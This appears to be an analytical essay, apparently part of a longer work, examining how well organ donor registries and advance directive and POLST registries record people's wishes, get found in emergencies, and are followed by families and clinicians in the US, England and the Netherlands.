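Joining a donor register brings no practical benefit to the person who joins, and few people seek one out. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which oversees the American transplant system, surveyed 10,008 adults between September 2024 and February 2025 for its *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025). It found that 93% supported donation and 54% had signed up. Of those who had signed up, 89% did so through a motor vehicle office. In California, about 99% of the 20 million registered donors signed up this way, according to Donate Life California's *California DMV Enhances Donor Registry Removal Process* (2026).

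The registration rate depends on who is counted as wanting to donate. Among supporters of donation who knew whether they were registered, 60% had signed up. But people can support donation without wanting to donate their own organs. Of the people who had not signed up, 47% wanted their organs donated, or about 22% of all adults. Adding the 54% who had signed up means 75% of adults want to donate, and about 71% of them are registered. Both rates may be too high, since only about 3% of the people contacted by phone took part, and the other four-fifths of the sample answered online.

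Willing people who had not signed up explained why in their own words. The most common reason was their health (30%), followed by needing more information (21%) and fear that doctors would not treat them in an emergency (16%). A better form would do little to reduce that fear.

Registries are now asking people at times other than licence renewal. California added a donor registration box to its state tax return in 2026, and about 160,000 people ticked it in six months. Donate Life America's *More than 130,000 Individuals Register to Save Lives Through MyChart* (2026) covers a prompt in a widely used patient portal. More than 20,000 people registered that way in December 2025, compared with about 11,000 a month through what had been the national register's leading route. Neither count has a comparison group, and some of these people would have said yes at their next licence renewal. The low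 completion rate in the British experiment also showed that asking online does not guarantee many registrations.

### Forcing a yes or a no

Hertwig's proposal to require a yes or no has been tested in California, where the old form let people say yes or leave the question blank and the new one required an answer. The hope was that people distracted by other business at the counter would say yes if they had to think about it (WWNO 2015). In *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, the economists Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth (2014) compared 6 million choices made before and after the change with those of 60 million people in 25 other states, and found that registration fell.

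In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (2025), Kessler and Roth later varied the wording of the question in an experiment where Massachusetts residents could change their real donor status. They also gathered registration data from other states that had changed their wording. The wording had almost no effect in either case. Johnson and Goldstein had found a gap of 37 percentage points between the same two kinds of question, but their participants' answers were hypothetical.

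Requiring an answer can also make donation less likely later. In the 2014 paper, people were less willing to donate a dead person's organs if the person had said no than if the person had not said yes. This is a drawback for transplant services, but requiring an answer may improve a registry meant to record wishes, because relatives can't tell from a blank whether the person objected or just skipped the question.

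### The removals of 2025

Donors can also leave a registry, and unusually many did in 2025. In July, *The New York Times* reported cases in which teams began preparing to recover organs from patients who still showed signs of life. A federal review of 351 cases in which donation had not gone ahead found nearly 30% concerning, and in 73 the patient had neurological signs that should have ruled out donation, according to The Economic Standard.

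Kentucky had already seen a smaller wave of removals. WDRB reported that the head of the state's procurement organisation told Congress that more than 2,100 people had left its register between September and December 2024, over 1,000 of them in October. After the July 2025 article, Donate Life California counted more than 2,500 removals in a few days. Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists* (2026) puts the Californian total at over 5,400 within weeks, with more than 6,000 removals in Texas and 2,500 in Arizona during July. In ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan donor registry drops amid national organ donation probe* (2025), the head of Michigan's procurement organisation said removals were about 55% higher than a year earlier.

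Donate Life America, which runs the national register, reported a 700% rise in removals, to an average of 412 a day, which implies about 50 a day beforehand. That average can't include every state register, since California alone was losing people faster at the height of the scare. But the losses were small relative to the size of the registers. California's removals amounted to about 0.03% of its donors. Arizona gained 224,416 first-time donors in 2025, according to Donor Network of Arizona's *Arizona Organ Donors Set New Lifesaving Records in 2025* (2026), or roughly 18,700 a month, against 2,500 removals in its worst month. Donate Life America gave its national total as "more than 170 million" both early in 2025 and a year later, a figure too rounded to show these gains and losses.

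In 2025 the supply of kidneys from deceased donors also fell for the first time in more than a decade, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Removals can hardly be the direct cause. Only about three in a thousand people die in a way that allows donation, so even 150,000 removals, a year's worth at 412 a day, would mean roughly 450 fewer donors, spread over decades. If the scandal did reduce donation that quickly, it was more likely because relatives refused or hospital teams became more cautious.

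### Advance directives need more than a reminder

Completing an advance directive takes more thought than signing up for either of the other registries, and the benefit may be decades away. People are asked about organ donation when they renew a licence, but no routine errand raises the question of a directive. Kuldeep Yadav and colleagues reviewed 150 studies published between 2011 and 2016 and found that about 37% of American adults had completed a directive of some kind. The rate was 38% among people with chronic illnesses and 33% among healthy adults, so being ill seems to make little difference.

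I.M. Matters' *Advance care planning increased with patient-facing interventions* (2025) reports a trial at University of California health systems that tested how far clinics can raise that number. The 5,810 patients, at 50 primary care clinics, were seriously ill and had no directive or POLST form in their electronic record. The researchers randomly assigned each clinic to one of three groups. Patients in the first group received a patient portal message with a link to a directive, and a paper copy by post. The second group also received a link to PREPARE, a care-planning website, and a leaflet about it. The third group received all of this, and a health navigator (a staff member who helps patients through the process) also contacted them.

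| What patients received | Directive or POLST on record after 24 months |
|---|---|
| Messages and form | 13.7% |
| Messages, form and website | 12.7% |
| Messages, form, website and navigator | 19.8% |

Adding the website made no measurable difference. After adjustment for differences between patients and clinics, the navigator group was 4.6 percentage points ahead of the first group (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.4) and 5.5 points ahead of the second (0.8 to 10.2). The first difference means about one extra document for every 22 patients (95% confidence interval one in 12 to one in 125). Doctors also recorded more conversations about future care in the navigator group, by 4 to 5 points, but patients' use of health care did not differ. An editorial on the trial questioned whether the gain justified the cost of the navigators.

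Every group received some kind of prompt, so the trial can't show how many patients would have completed a form without one. Even the navigators' personal approach achieved little among people with an obvious reason to plan, since four in five patients in that group still had no document on record after two years.

### Who is missing

In HRSA's survey, registration varied widely by race and income. The table shows the share who had signed up among people who either had signed up or wanted to donate.

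| Group | Signed up | Not signed up, but wants to donate | Registration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 54% | 22% | 71% |
| White | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| Asian | 40% | 28% | 59% |
| Black | 36% | 27% | 57% |
| Income under $30,000 | 43% | 24% | 64% |
| Income $100,000 or more | 62% | 19% | 76% |

A register therefore exaggerates the differences in willingness between groups. White adults were 23 points more likely than Black adults to have signed up, but only about 16 points more likely to want to donate. As a measure of public opinion, the register understates willingness to donate most among Black and Asian Americans. The do-not-call list probably understates objections to calls in poorer and Spanish-speaking areas in a similar way, so a low count there is weak evidence that residents don't mind the calls.

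The national donor total of 170 million may also count some people twice, because 52 state and territorial registers operate alongside the national one, according to AOPO, the association of procurement organisations. If 54% of American adults have signed up, that is about 145 million people. Duplicates could explain part of the gap, as could registered teenagers and people who have forgotten that they ticked a box years ago.

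An organ donor registry may not record objections. Virginia's includes only people who said yes, its director told KFF Health News. Staff who search such a list can't tell whether someone who isn't on it objected, was never asked, or joined and later left. People who removed their names in 2025 to make sure nobody would take their organs may therefore also need to record a refusal, because in many states relatives can still decide for someone who recorded nothing.

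## Writing down a medical wish and finding it in time

For an advance directive to work, it has to fit whatever has gone wrong years after the patient completed it, and a clinician has to have it in hand before making the decision. In a cardiac arrest, that means within minutes.

In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) listed five conditions for living wills to work. People must have one, know what treatment they would want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider argued that living wills mostly fail these conditions and always will, so governments and hospitals should stop promoting them. They did not object to health care powers of attorney, and they could imagine recommending a living will to a patient with a clear diagnosis, an imminent crisis and strong, specific wishes.

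### Deciding about an illness that hasn't happened

Most people who write a living will don't know what illness they will have, what treatments doctors will offer or what the odds will be. Patients find such decisions hard even when they are already ill and can question a doctor. Fagerlin and Schneider cite evidence that people greatly overestimate how well CPR works. Even in Oregon, which had held two referendums on assisted suicide, only 46% of people knew that patients may legally stop life-sustaining treatment. Talking to a doctor may not help much. In one study, doctors discussing directives described either dire situations in which few people would want treatment or ones in which treatment would lead to recovery. They left out the difficult cases in between, such as surviving with a serious disability.

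Living wills therefore tend to be vague. That is probably why directives often fail to change treatment, because clinicians can't tell when to act on them, according to the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Statewide Registry of Advance Directives and Practitioner Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2020), a study of whether the state could build a registry. Suppose a woman with severe emphysema has refused life support "if I am terminally ill", and then arrives at hospital with pneumonia. The doctor has to judge whether she is terminally ill, and whether she meant to refuse a few days on a ventilator that might get her home again. A more detailed document would settle more of these questions, but she would have had to predict more to write it.

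A health care agent avoids this problem by deciding once the facts are known. Many patients seem to prefer that. In two large American studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71% and 78% of patients wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, even if it differed from their stated preference. Emergency doctors also find an agent more useful than a living will. For *Emergency Physicians' Experience with Advance Care Planning Documentation*, Lakin, Isaacs and colleagues (2016) surveyed 70 of them at two San Francisco hospitals. 37% rated living wills very or extremely helpful, compared with 78% for powers of attorney and 86% for POLST forms.

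### How long a wish lasts

Estimates of how stable treatment wishes are vary a good deal, partly because researchers count changes differently. Fagerlin and Schneider rely on a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which 71% of preferences stayed the same, with a range from 57% to 89%. Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences*, found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Wishes were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. Wishes to refuse treatment were also more stable than wishes to receive it.

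Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) are more pessimistic about whether seriously ill patients' wishes stay the same. Their newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, covered 25 studies and found ten in which at least half the patients changed their preferences. They recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance.

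The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues found more instability in studies that questioned patients more often, as expected, because the number of people who have ever changed their minds can only rise with each interview. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, 81% of 104 patients gave the same answer after a month, but 32% changed at least once over a follow-up of up to three months, in no consistent direction. Some people also change back. In a study Fagerlin and Schneider describe, patients wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a hospital stay but had almost returned to their original view three to six months later.

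A registry's usefulness depends on how likely a record is to match the patient's wish when someone needs it. A study of older Americans, summarised by Physician's Weekly, comes close to measuring this by comparing the same people's answers in two waves of a survey. Asked whether they would want life-prolonging treatment, 86% gave the same answer both times for severe disability and 76% for severe pain. People who had first refused treatment were more consistent, at 92% and 86% respectively. A recorded refusal therefore seems more reliable than a recorded request, which is fortunate, because a patient could die if doctors follow an outdated refusal. But people often don't notice that their views have changed, so they have little reason to correct the record.

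An advance directive always favours the earlier wish, but it is not always clear which wish should count. In a study of eighteen women in a natural childbirth class, many wanted to avoid anaesthesia before labour, shifted towards avoiding pain during labour, and after the birth again preferred to do without anaesthesia next time.

### What the form suggests

A form's wording can also change people's answers. In one experiment that Fagerlin and Schneider report, 201 older people considered different descriptions of the same medical intervention. 12% accepted it after a negative description, 18% after wording from a real advance directive, and 30% after a positive description. Over three-quarters of the participants changed their minds at least once as the description changed.

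Pre-ticked options also influence answers, much as defaults do in organ donation. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* tested this with Chinese cancer patients near the end of life. When comfort care was already ticked, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% on a version of the form with nothing ticked. When life extension was already ticked, 66.0% chose it, compared with 37.2% on the unticked version of that form.

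The researchers' conclusion that these patients had no strong preferences about treatment goes a little too far, since two-thirds of those whose form had comfort care already ticked rejected it. On the two forms with nothing ticked, 58.1% and 37.2% of patients chose life extension, so layout or chance may account for some of the apparent effect of the ticks. Still, a doctor reading such a record years later can't tell whether the patient ticked a box or left it as it was already ticked on the form.

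### Turning a wish into an order

Doctors in Oregon began developing the POLST form in 1991 to deal with vague directives. Because the form is a medical order, a clinician goes through the options with the patient before signing it. According to *Paramedic use of the Physician Order for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST)*, section A covers cardiac arrest, and section B covers patients who still have a pulse or are breathing. Each section offers a few packages of care that include or exclude measures such as a breathing tube or a trip to hospital.

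POLST forms are easier to apply because a paramedic can check for a pulse and breathing without judging whether the patient is terminally ill. Patients also tend to complete them near death, so they have less time to change their minds. The Illinois report cites a study of 18,285 Oregonians who died in 2010 and 2011, in which more than half of the forms dated from the last two months of life.

Critics argue that a standing order makes sense only for patients whose preferences will hold over time and in any situation they are likely to face. *POLST*, a guide for doctors from Physicians Insurance, reports this objection and a reply from Susan Tolle, a leader of the Oregon programme, who argues that a properly completed form does reflect the patient's wishes and that patients without one go to hospital by default. Her reply is a good one for patients who want to stay out of intensive care, but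 weaker for those who want full treatment, because they would normally get it without a form.

Many POLST forms request full treatment. In a study by the Oregon researcher Kelly Vranas and colleagues at an Oregon hospital, 52% of patients with a form had orders for full treatment. Vranas, quoted in *POLST Forms Not Always Used as Intended, Rarely Accessed in EDs*, warns that health systems that treat POLST completion as a mark of quality end up with forms from people who are too healthy to need them.

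Clinicians also misread the forms. In one survey of emergency medical technicians, 93% found POLST useful in cardiac arrest, but only 63% found it useful for patients with a pulse. Relias Media's *Study* reports an experiment in which emergency providers considered medical scenarios with completed forms and often disagreed on what to do. The researchers noted that staff commonly take "do not resuscitate" to mean "do not treat".

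The wording may contribute to that mistake. *Finding, understanding, and acting on CPR orders* (Miles, Catron and colleagues, 2026) compared the CPR sections of forms from 51 American jurisdictions. Most used the same medical trigger but described it in different terms, and the "no CPR" option contained little about what care to give instead. The researchers analysed the documents but did not test how people respond to them, so they can't show how often the wording leads to mistakes.

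### Looking up a form in Oregon

A POLST registry is mainly a backup for the paper form. Under an Oregon law that took effect in December 2009, clinicians must send completed forms to the state registry unless the patient opts out. *Changes Over Time in the Oregon Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Registry* reports that the registry has received more than 350,000 forms for over 220,000 patients. Patients therefore don't have to remember to register a form, as they usually would with a living will. An emergency team would then use the registry roughly as follows:

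1. The team looks for the paper form, which is usually brightly coloured so that staff will notice it.
2. If the form is missing, the team finds out who the patient is from a relative, a wallet or an earlier hospital record.
3. Hospital staff click on the form in the electronic record, or phone the registry.
4. Someone matches the patient to an entry and picks out the most recent form.
5. The team checks that the form is valid and follows section A or B, depending on the patient's condition.

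If responders can't find a patient's written wishes, they must try everything possible to keep the patient alive, according to National POLST's *Who is a POLST form for?*. This does little harm to a patient who wants full treatment, but a patient who refused it may wake up on a ventilator.

Other states offer slower access. GAO found that in 2018, clinicians in West Virginia could get documents by phone during business hours or by fax, which is little help in an emergency at night. The Illinois report suggests that emergency dispatchers look up the form and pass the orders to the ambulance crew, so the crew can concentrate on the patient.

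### What emergency staff find

In Lakin and colleagues' survey, 74% of doctors needed these documents at least once a week. Doctors were confident of finding them in the electronic record in only 31% of responses. The figure was 55% at the university hospital and 9% at the county hospital, which used different software. The survey took place in 2012 and 2013, and it measured doctors' confidence, which may differ from their success in finding the documents.

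In *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease*, Russell, Hall and colleagues timed how long it took to find patients' resuscitation wishes. Over the summer of 2016, one researcher at a Canadian hospital looked for the wishes of 85 emergency patients with conditions such as metastatic cancer or dementia, checking any papers that came with them and then the electronic record. For 54 patients (63%), the researcher found nothing within 15 minutes. The search took less than a minute when the document was behind a single icon on the patient's home page, but over four minutes on average when it was in old letters and summaries.

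The researcher also interviewed 32 of the patients or their representatives. Twenty did not want resuscitation, and ten of those had no record of it. Twelve had an advance directive, but only one had brought it with them. Existing records matched the current wish in 13 of 15 comparisons, so in this small group missing records were a bigger problem than outdated ones. But the study can't distinguish patients who had never recorded a wish from those whose records the hospital lacked.

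Eygnor, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status*, checked 9,321 visits by high-risk patients to nine Pennsylvania emergency departments in 2023. The record contained a POLST form in 4.2% of visits, a living will in 5.4%, and an advance directive of any kind in about 27%. An initial automated count was too high because it included visits where staff had ticked a box to show they had asked about a document. In *Availability of Advance Care Planning Documentation for Older Emergency Department Patients* (2017), 59% of the 104 older patients reported having completed some kind of document. If a similar share of the Pennsylvania patients had completed one, their hospitals held fewer than half of the documents, though the two groups may well have differed.

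Staff may not read a document even when it is on file. Vranas and colleagues studied 26,128 adults who came to the Oregon hospital's emergency department in 2015 and 2016. They found evidence that staff had opened the POLST form before admission for only 6.4% of the 1,769 patients who had one. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units*, a review of 17 studies, includes a survey in which 91% of health workers did not regularly check for directives.

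Of these figures, Oregon's is closest to the retrieval rate in the formula for a registry's effect. Taken at face value, it would mean the registry could change the outcome for at most 6.4% of patients with forms, even if clinicians followed every form they saw. But many patients can speak for themselves or have a relative with them, so a doctor who asks has less need to open the form.

Turnbull, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating the impact of POLST forms on hospital care*, followed patients who wanted to avoid intubation or CPR to see when the form makes a difference. Among those who returned to hospital alone and unable to communicate, doctors entered an order reflecting that wish after a median of 1.2 hours with a form and 27.1 hours without. Among the others, the medians were 16.4 and 25.4 hours, a difference that could have been chance. Fewer than 10% of patients with unplanned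 readmissions were both alone and unable to communicate. A fair test of a registry would measure the retrieval of forms for these patients, but Turnbull and colleagues note that state registry data can't identify them.

### Keeping a registry going

State registries also have trouble staying current and funded. GAO found that Idaho's promotion of advance care planning had greatly increased the number of documents people sent in, and that the registry office didn't have enough staff to keep up. Staff also had to remove duplicates and the records of people who had died. In Washington State, a registry of living wills had closed by 2018.

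The Illinois report recommended accepting only POLST forms at first, because clinicians must follow them. It also recommended paying a private company to run the system. Even this reduced version lacked funding in 2020. The plan would have left out forms completed before the launch, so a doctor who found nothing couldn't conclude that no form existed. The report warns that clinicians may stop searching if they often find nothing. Low registration could therefore make them less likely to find the forms that are registered.

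The same problems persist in 2026. *Why America Still Can't Honor End-of-Life Wishes* (White, 2026) argues that states still haven't agreed on how to capture a POLST form. One clinic may store a scanned image and another a computer-readable file, and an ambulance crew may not be able to see either. White adds that a central platform can disappear if nobody plans for its long-term costs.

Scotland did better with a system that takes its data from records family doctors already keep and updates twice a day. *Crash course in EPaCCS (Electronic Palliative Care Coordination Systems)* cites an audit in the Lothian region. Out-of-hours services had electronic information for 49% of specialist palliative care patients in 2008 and, after the system's introduction, for 75% in 2012 and 71% in 2013. The audit didn't measure how often staff used the records.

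### One patient, from form to bedside

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with advanced heart failure doesn't want CPR but would accept other hospital treatment. Her wish could get lost at eight points.

1. **Conversation.** Her doctor has to make time to discuss it. Such conversations take nearly 40 minutes on average, according to the Illinois report, and more than 40% of physicians in a state survey cited lack of time as an obstacle.
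2. **Completion.** The clinician has to sign the form and avoid contradictory orders. In the same survey, 38% of physicians reported forms that the attending clinician had not signed. Studies have found contradictory orders in between 0.1% and 7% of registered forms.
3. **Submission.** The clinic has to send the form in, and the registry has to enter it. If she collapses that evening, the form may not be there yet.
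4. **Updating.** If she signs a new form during a hospital stay, the registry needs that one too. If she moves in with her daughter in another state, her form may not be valid there.
5. **The home.** When she collapses, the crew looks for the paper form. In *Investigating the impact of ambulance service models on paramedic delivery*, a study in England, crews concentrated on finding paper documents even though an electronic store existed. Some documents were missing from it, and some crews doubted that the stored versions were current or wanted to see the originals.
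6. **Identification.** If she collapses in a shop without her handbag, nobody can search for her by name.
7. **The hospital.** Staff there may have to find the form again in their own system. At one Texas medical centre, directives were in seven different places within a single record system and took an average of 4.3 minutes to find, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Finding advance directives in an EHR*.
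8. **Interpretation.** If she still has a pulse, the doctor has to realise that her refusal of CPR doesn't rule out treating her heart failure.

If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed about 66% of the time. At 90% per step, that would fall to about 43%.

The steps don't all depend on one another, however. A paper form on the fridge still works if the clinic never sent in a copy, and a registry entry still works if the paper is lost. If the crew found each one half the time, independently, it would find at least one 75% of the time. But an unsigned or contradictory form would be useless in both places.

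## When relatives and doctors override the record

Even when a record reaches the bedside, someone still has to act on it. Relatives may object to donation by a registered donor, and doctors may treat a patient who refused treatment in writing. These overrides don't always go against what the person wanted, because the record may be old or may not fit the situation.

### Who has the last word on donation

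Relatives in England have more power in hospital than the law gives them. Under the 2019 Act, which introduced deemed consent in May 2020, their role is to support the decision the person made in life (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024, *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*). In practice, staff usually stop the donation process if the family objects, which the Human Tissue Authority's code permits. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, a study of English and Spanish documents, reports that the English register has no legal status, so relatives can easily override a registered decision to donate.

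American law protects a registration more strongly. Nearly every state has adopted the revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model statute. Under it, relatives can't revoke an adult's gift, so staff inform them of the donation instead of asking permission. Relatives can't overturn a recorded refusal either. But the statute sets no penalty for an organ recovery organisation that gives way to a distressed family. Chon, Josephson and colleagues (2014), in *When the Living and the Deceased Cannot Agree on Organ Donation*, surveyed these organisations and found that most had gone ahead with a donation over a family's objection, though practice varied.

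### Nine combinations, one difference

The family's power explains why changing the default achieves so little. *Opt-out policies capacity to increase organ donors is limited* (Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado) compares the outcomes under opt-in and opt-out for all nine combinations of the person's wish and the family's wish, each of which can be yes, no or unknown. The percentages in the table are shares of 1,039 potential donors in the Netherlands in 2018, when the country still used opt-in.

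| Person's wish | Family in favour | Family against | Family's view unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (22%) | Donation (19%) | Depends on whether the family has a veto (3%) | Donation (0%) |
| No (15%) | No donation | No donation | No donation |
| Unknown (63%) | Donation (16%) | No donation (43%) | **Donation only under opt-out (4%)** |

The default changes the outcome only when nobody knows what either the person or the family wants. This may happen because the person has no close relatives, or because staff can't reach the relatives in time or the relatives can't agree. Such situations made up between 0% and 5% of cases in the six countries with full data, which is why the direct effect that Dallacker and colleagues cite is small.

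In the Dutch figures, 22% of potential donors would donate under opt-in and 85% under opt-out if staff followed only the person's wish. With a family veto, the shares are 35% and 39%. Relatives therefore add donors under opt-in, by agreeing on behalf of people who said nothing, and remove many under opt-out.

Even the one remaining difference may not exist in England. If a person recorded no decision and staff can't find any family, the law allows them to treat the person as having consented, but guidance advises them not to proceed, according to the study of English and Spanish documents.

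The analysis treats the family's view as fixed, so it leaves out any effect the default may have on that view. Molina-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the default could make relatives either more or less willing to agree. Relatives in Wales became more willing within three years of the switch to opt-out, whereas refusals rose sharply in Chile. Abadie and Gay's model, in which relatives treat silence under opt-out as weak evidence of willingness, depends entirely on this indirect effect, for which England provides a test.

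### Consent in England after 2020

The government wanted England's opt-out law to raise the consent rate, which is the share of conversations with relatives about donation that end in consent. The rate rose from 68% in 2019 to 69% in 2020, then fell every year to 57% in 2025, according to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*.

McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues, who were commissioned to evaluate the law, think it very unlikely that deemed consent caused the fall. Their *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England* (2024) points out that the law took effect during the pandemic, when the government had postponed its publicity campaign indefinitely and hospitals had changed their criteria for accepting donors.

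Consent to organ donation also fell in parts of the UK where the law did not change during the periods measured. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* (O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compares April to June 2019 with the same months of 2023. Consent fell from 68.3% to 63.2% in England, and from 63.6% to 56.3% in Wales, which had used opt-out since 2015. In Northern Ireland it fell from 78.9% in 2020/21 to 64.9% in 2022/23, before opt-out began there in June 2023, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025). The Welsh and Northern Irish figures rest on small numbers, but a new law can't explain the declines there.

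Declining trust in the health service is a plausible cause of the fall in family consent. In YouGov polls, 70% of people rated the NHS as good in 2020, while more than 60% have rated it as bad since October 2022. The five-year review of England and the Netherlands reports a correlation of 0.73 between public opinion of the NHS and family consent. This is weak evidence, because any two series that fall over the same few years will correlate.

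After the Netherlands recorded a decision for every adult and entered people who didn't reply as having "no objection", overall consent to donation, counting those who had refused, went from about 34% to 36%, a difference that could be chance. The family consent rate rose from 42% in 2019 to 60% in 2021, but it covers only families whom staff approached. Much of the rise came from many more people registering a no, which meant staff stopped approaching their families. Among potential donors in intensive care, the share with a registered no went from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Families turned down more than half of the possible donations from people listed as having no objection.

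### How relatives understood silence

The English evaluation included interviews with 103 relatives and friends of 83 potential donors. Most felt that the decision was theirs, whether the person had registered, told them their wishes or said nothing. They regarded joining the register as a real choice, but not staying silent. One relative said that no husband or child should have the right to override a decision to donate if the person had filled in the form. But families do not always refuse when the person has said nothing. In the first 18 months of the Welsh law, they supported donation in 28 of the 46 cases where consent was deemed, according to *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation*.

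Relatives tended to wonder whether the person would have wanted the operation, while the people who wrote the law were thinking about whether the person would have wanted to save lives. The evaluators found that relatives often replaced the person's decision with their own judgement, especially when consent was deemed.

The consent procedure may encourage families to override the record. Deemed consent covers ordinary transplants of the main organs and tissues, but staff need someone's explicit permission for research, training or new kinds of transplant. A nurse may therefore tell a family that consent to an ordinary transplant is presumed, then ask them to decide about the other uses.

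The interviews are better evidence of how relatives think than of how often they object. In the evaluation's lay report, relatives fully supported donation in 37% of the 83 cases, supported it for only some organs, tissues or procedures in 49%, and refused outright in 13%. Nationally, more than a third of families were refusing at the time, so those who refused were probably less willing to be interviewed.

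### What staff did with the law

Specialist nurses lead the conversations with families. The evaluators surveyed 244 health workers, then 738, and interviewed 59. Staff supported the law in principle, but many doubted that it would raise consent by itself. The nurses had received training but felt they had no new way to influence a grieving family. One nurse thought the word "law" sounded almost like a threat. Other hospital staff were told not to mention donation to families, and many thought this harmful. Staff received regular audit figures showing no gain in consent, and their enthusiasm declined.

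Official advice has since moved away from citing the law to bereaved relatives. In 2025 a working group led by the health department and NHS Blood and Transplant recommended that staff talk instead about the person's values and the good that donation does, because it feared that citing the law could provoke resistance. The group saw no need to change the law, but the evaluators wanted decisions on the register to have more legal force, and regular reminders to keep them up to date.

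### Registered and unregistered donors

In the UK in the year to March 2025, the gap between people who had recorded a wish and people who hadn't was much larger than any effect of the default.

| What the person had decided | Conversations | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, on the register | 1,164 | 85.7% |
| Yes, by any means, including the register | 1,292 | 86.5% |
| Nothing, with consent deemed | 1,003 | 48.2% |
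| Nothing, and deemed consent did not apply (children, for example) | 300 | 37.7% |
| No | 316 | 0% |

The following year, consent fell to 57% overall and to 45% in cases where the law presumes consent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026). Families refused in 602 of those 1,092 cases, and families overruled a known wish to donate in 167 cases. Almost 90% of families who knew of such a wish supported it.

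The overall consent rate is a poor measure of whether hospitals respect wishes, because the 316 refusals lower it even though staff followed every one. Without them, the rate for 2024/25 would have been 66% instead of 58.8%.

The gap between 85.7% and 48.2% suggests that registration raises the chance of donation by up to 37 points. The real gain is probably smaller, since people who register may also have more sympathetic families, and some who say nothing don't want to donate. One sign of this selection is that the 128 people in the table who had said yes somewhere other than the register had a consent rate of about 94%, higher than the rate for registered donors. But staff often learn of a spoken wish from the family, and relatives who oppose donation have little reason to mention it.

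An American-style rule would have prevented the 175 cases in 2024/25 in which British families overruled a known decision to donate, raising the consent rate by about six percentage points. It would not have affected the 520 families who rejected deemed consent, because American relatives also decide for people who recorded nothing. It might also lose some goodwill among relatives, whose help staff need with the medical history that makes a transplant safe.

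NHS Blood and Transplant estimates that the 769 refusals in 2025/26 prevented more than 2,000 transplants, assuming three organs per donor. This is somewhat too high, because some donations don't go ahead even with consent. In 2024/25, 93% of consented donors who had died by brain-death criteria went on to donate, compared with 73% of those whose hearts had to stop before donation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary Report for the 12 Month Period* (2025).

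### Whether care matches an advance directive

Organ donation either happens or doesn't, but to tell whether an advance directive was followed, researchers have to compare a written wish with weeks of treatment. They call a good match concordant care. A 2025 scoping review, which maps research without pooling the results, found 23 studies of concordant care. Ten reported more of it among people who had planned ahead, and ten reported little or no difference.

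One of the studies most favourable to advance directives is *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death* (Silveira, Kim and Langa, 2010). It drew on interviews with relatives and others close to 3,746 Americans aged 60 or over who had died between 2000 and 2006. About 30% had needed a treatment decision near the end of life but could not make it themselves, and two-thirds of that group had a directive. Among people with living wills, 83% of those who wanted limited care received it, as did 97% of those who wanted comfort care. Only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five got it. But the same person usually described both the wish and the treatment, months after the death, and may have remembered them as matching.

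*The impact of advance care planning on end of life care in elderly patients* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial that avoids some of these problems. The trial assigned 309 patients aged 80 or over at a Melbourne hospital to usual care or to planning with a trained facilitator. Within six months, 56 had died. Doctors knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who died in the planning group (86%), compared with 8 of 27 in the other group (30%). Relatives in the planning group also had less anxiety and depression. But the trial took place in one hospital, and its measure combined knowing a patient's wishes with following them. If nobody knew the wishes, the case counted as a failure even if the patient received the care they would have chosen.

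The benefit looks smaller in a trial of an advance care planning video in emergency departments. Among the 94 participants who died, the median concordance score was 10 with the video and 7 without. With so few deaths, a few cases could move either median. Randomisation balances the groups at the start of a trial, but the patients who later died may still have differed between them.

In the largest study, Fromme, Zive and colleagues (2014) matched death certificates for 58,000 people who died of natural causes in Oregon in 2010 and 2011 to the state's registry of POLST forms. Of people whose form asked for comfort care only, 6.4% died in hospital, compared with 22.4% of those with orders for limited treatment, 44.2% of those with orders for full treatment and 34.2% of those with no form. These differences are consistent with clinicians following the forms, but they don't prove it. People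 who choose comfort care are often already at home with hospice support and would have died there anyway. Dying in hospital is also weak evidence of what treatment a patient received.

Studies of treatment itself are less encouraging. Lee, Brumback and colleagues (2020) examined 1,818 patients with chronic illness and a POLST form who were in hospital in the last six months of life. Intensive care units admitted 31% of those with comfort-only orders, 46% of those with limited-treatment orders and 62% of those with full-treatment orders. Of the patients whose form limited treatment, 38% received intensive care that might have conflicted with the form. The forms appear to influence doctors' decisions but not determine them. Conflict was more common among patients with traumatic injuries and less common among those with cancer, so some doctors may have been treating an emergency the patient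 had never considered.

### Why concordance is hard to measure

Researchers need to know what the patient wanted at the moment of treatment, but by then the patient usually can't say. They have to use an older document or a relative's account, and either may be wrong. If the document says "no heroic measures", somebody also has to decide whether a week of antibiotics is a heroic measure.

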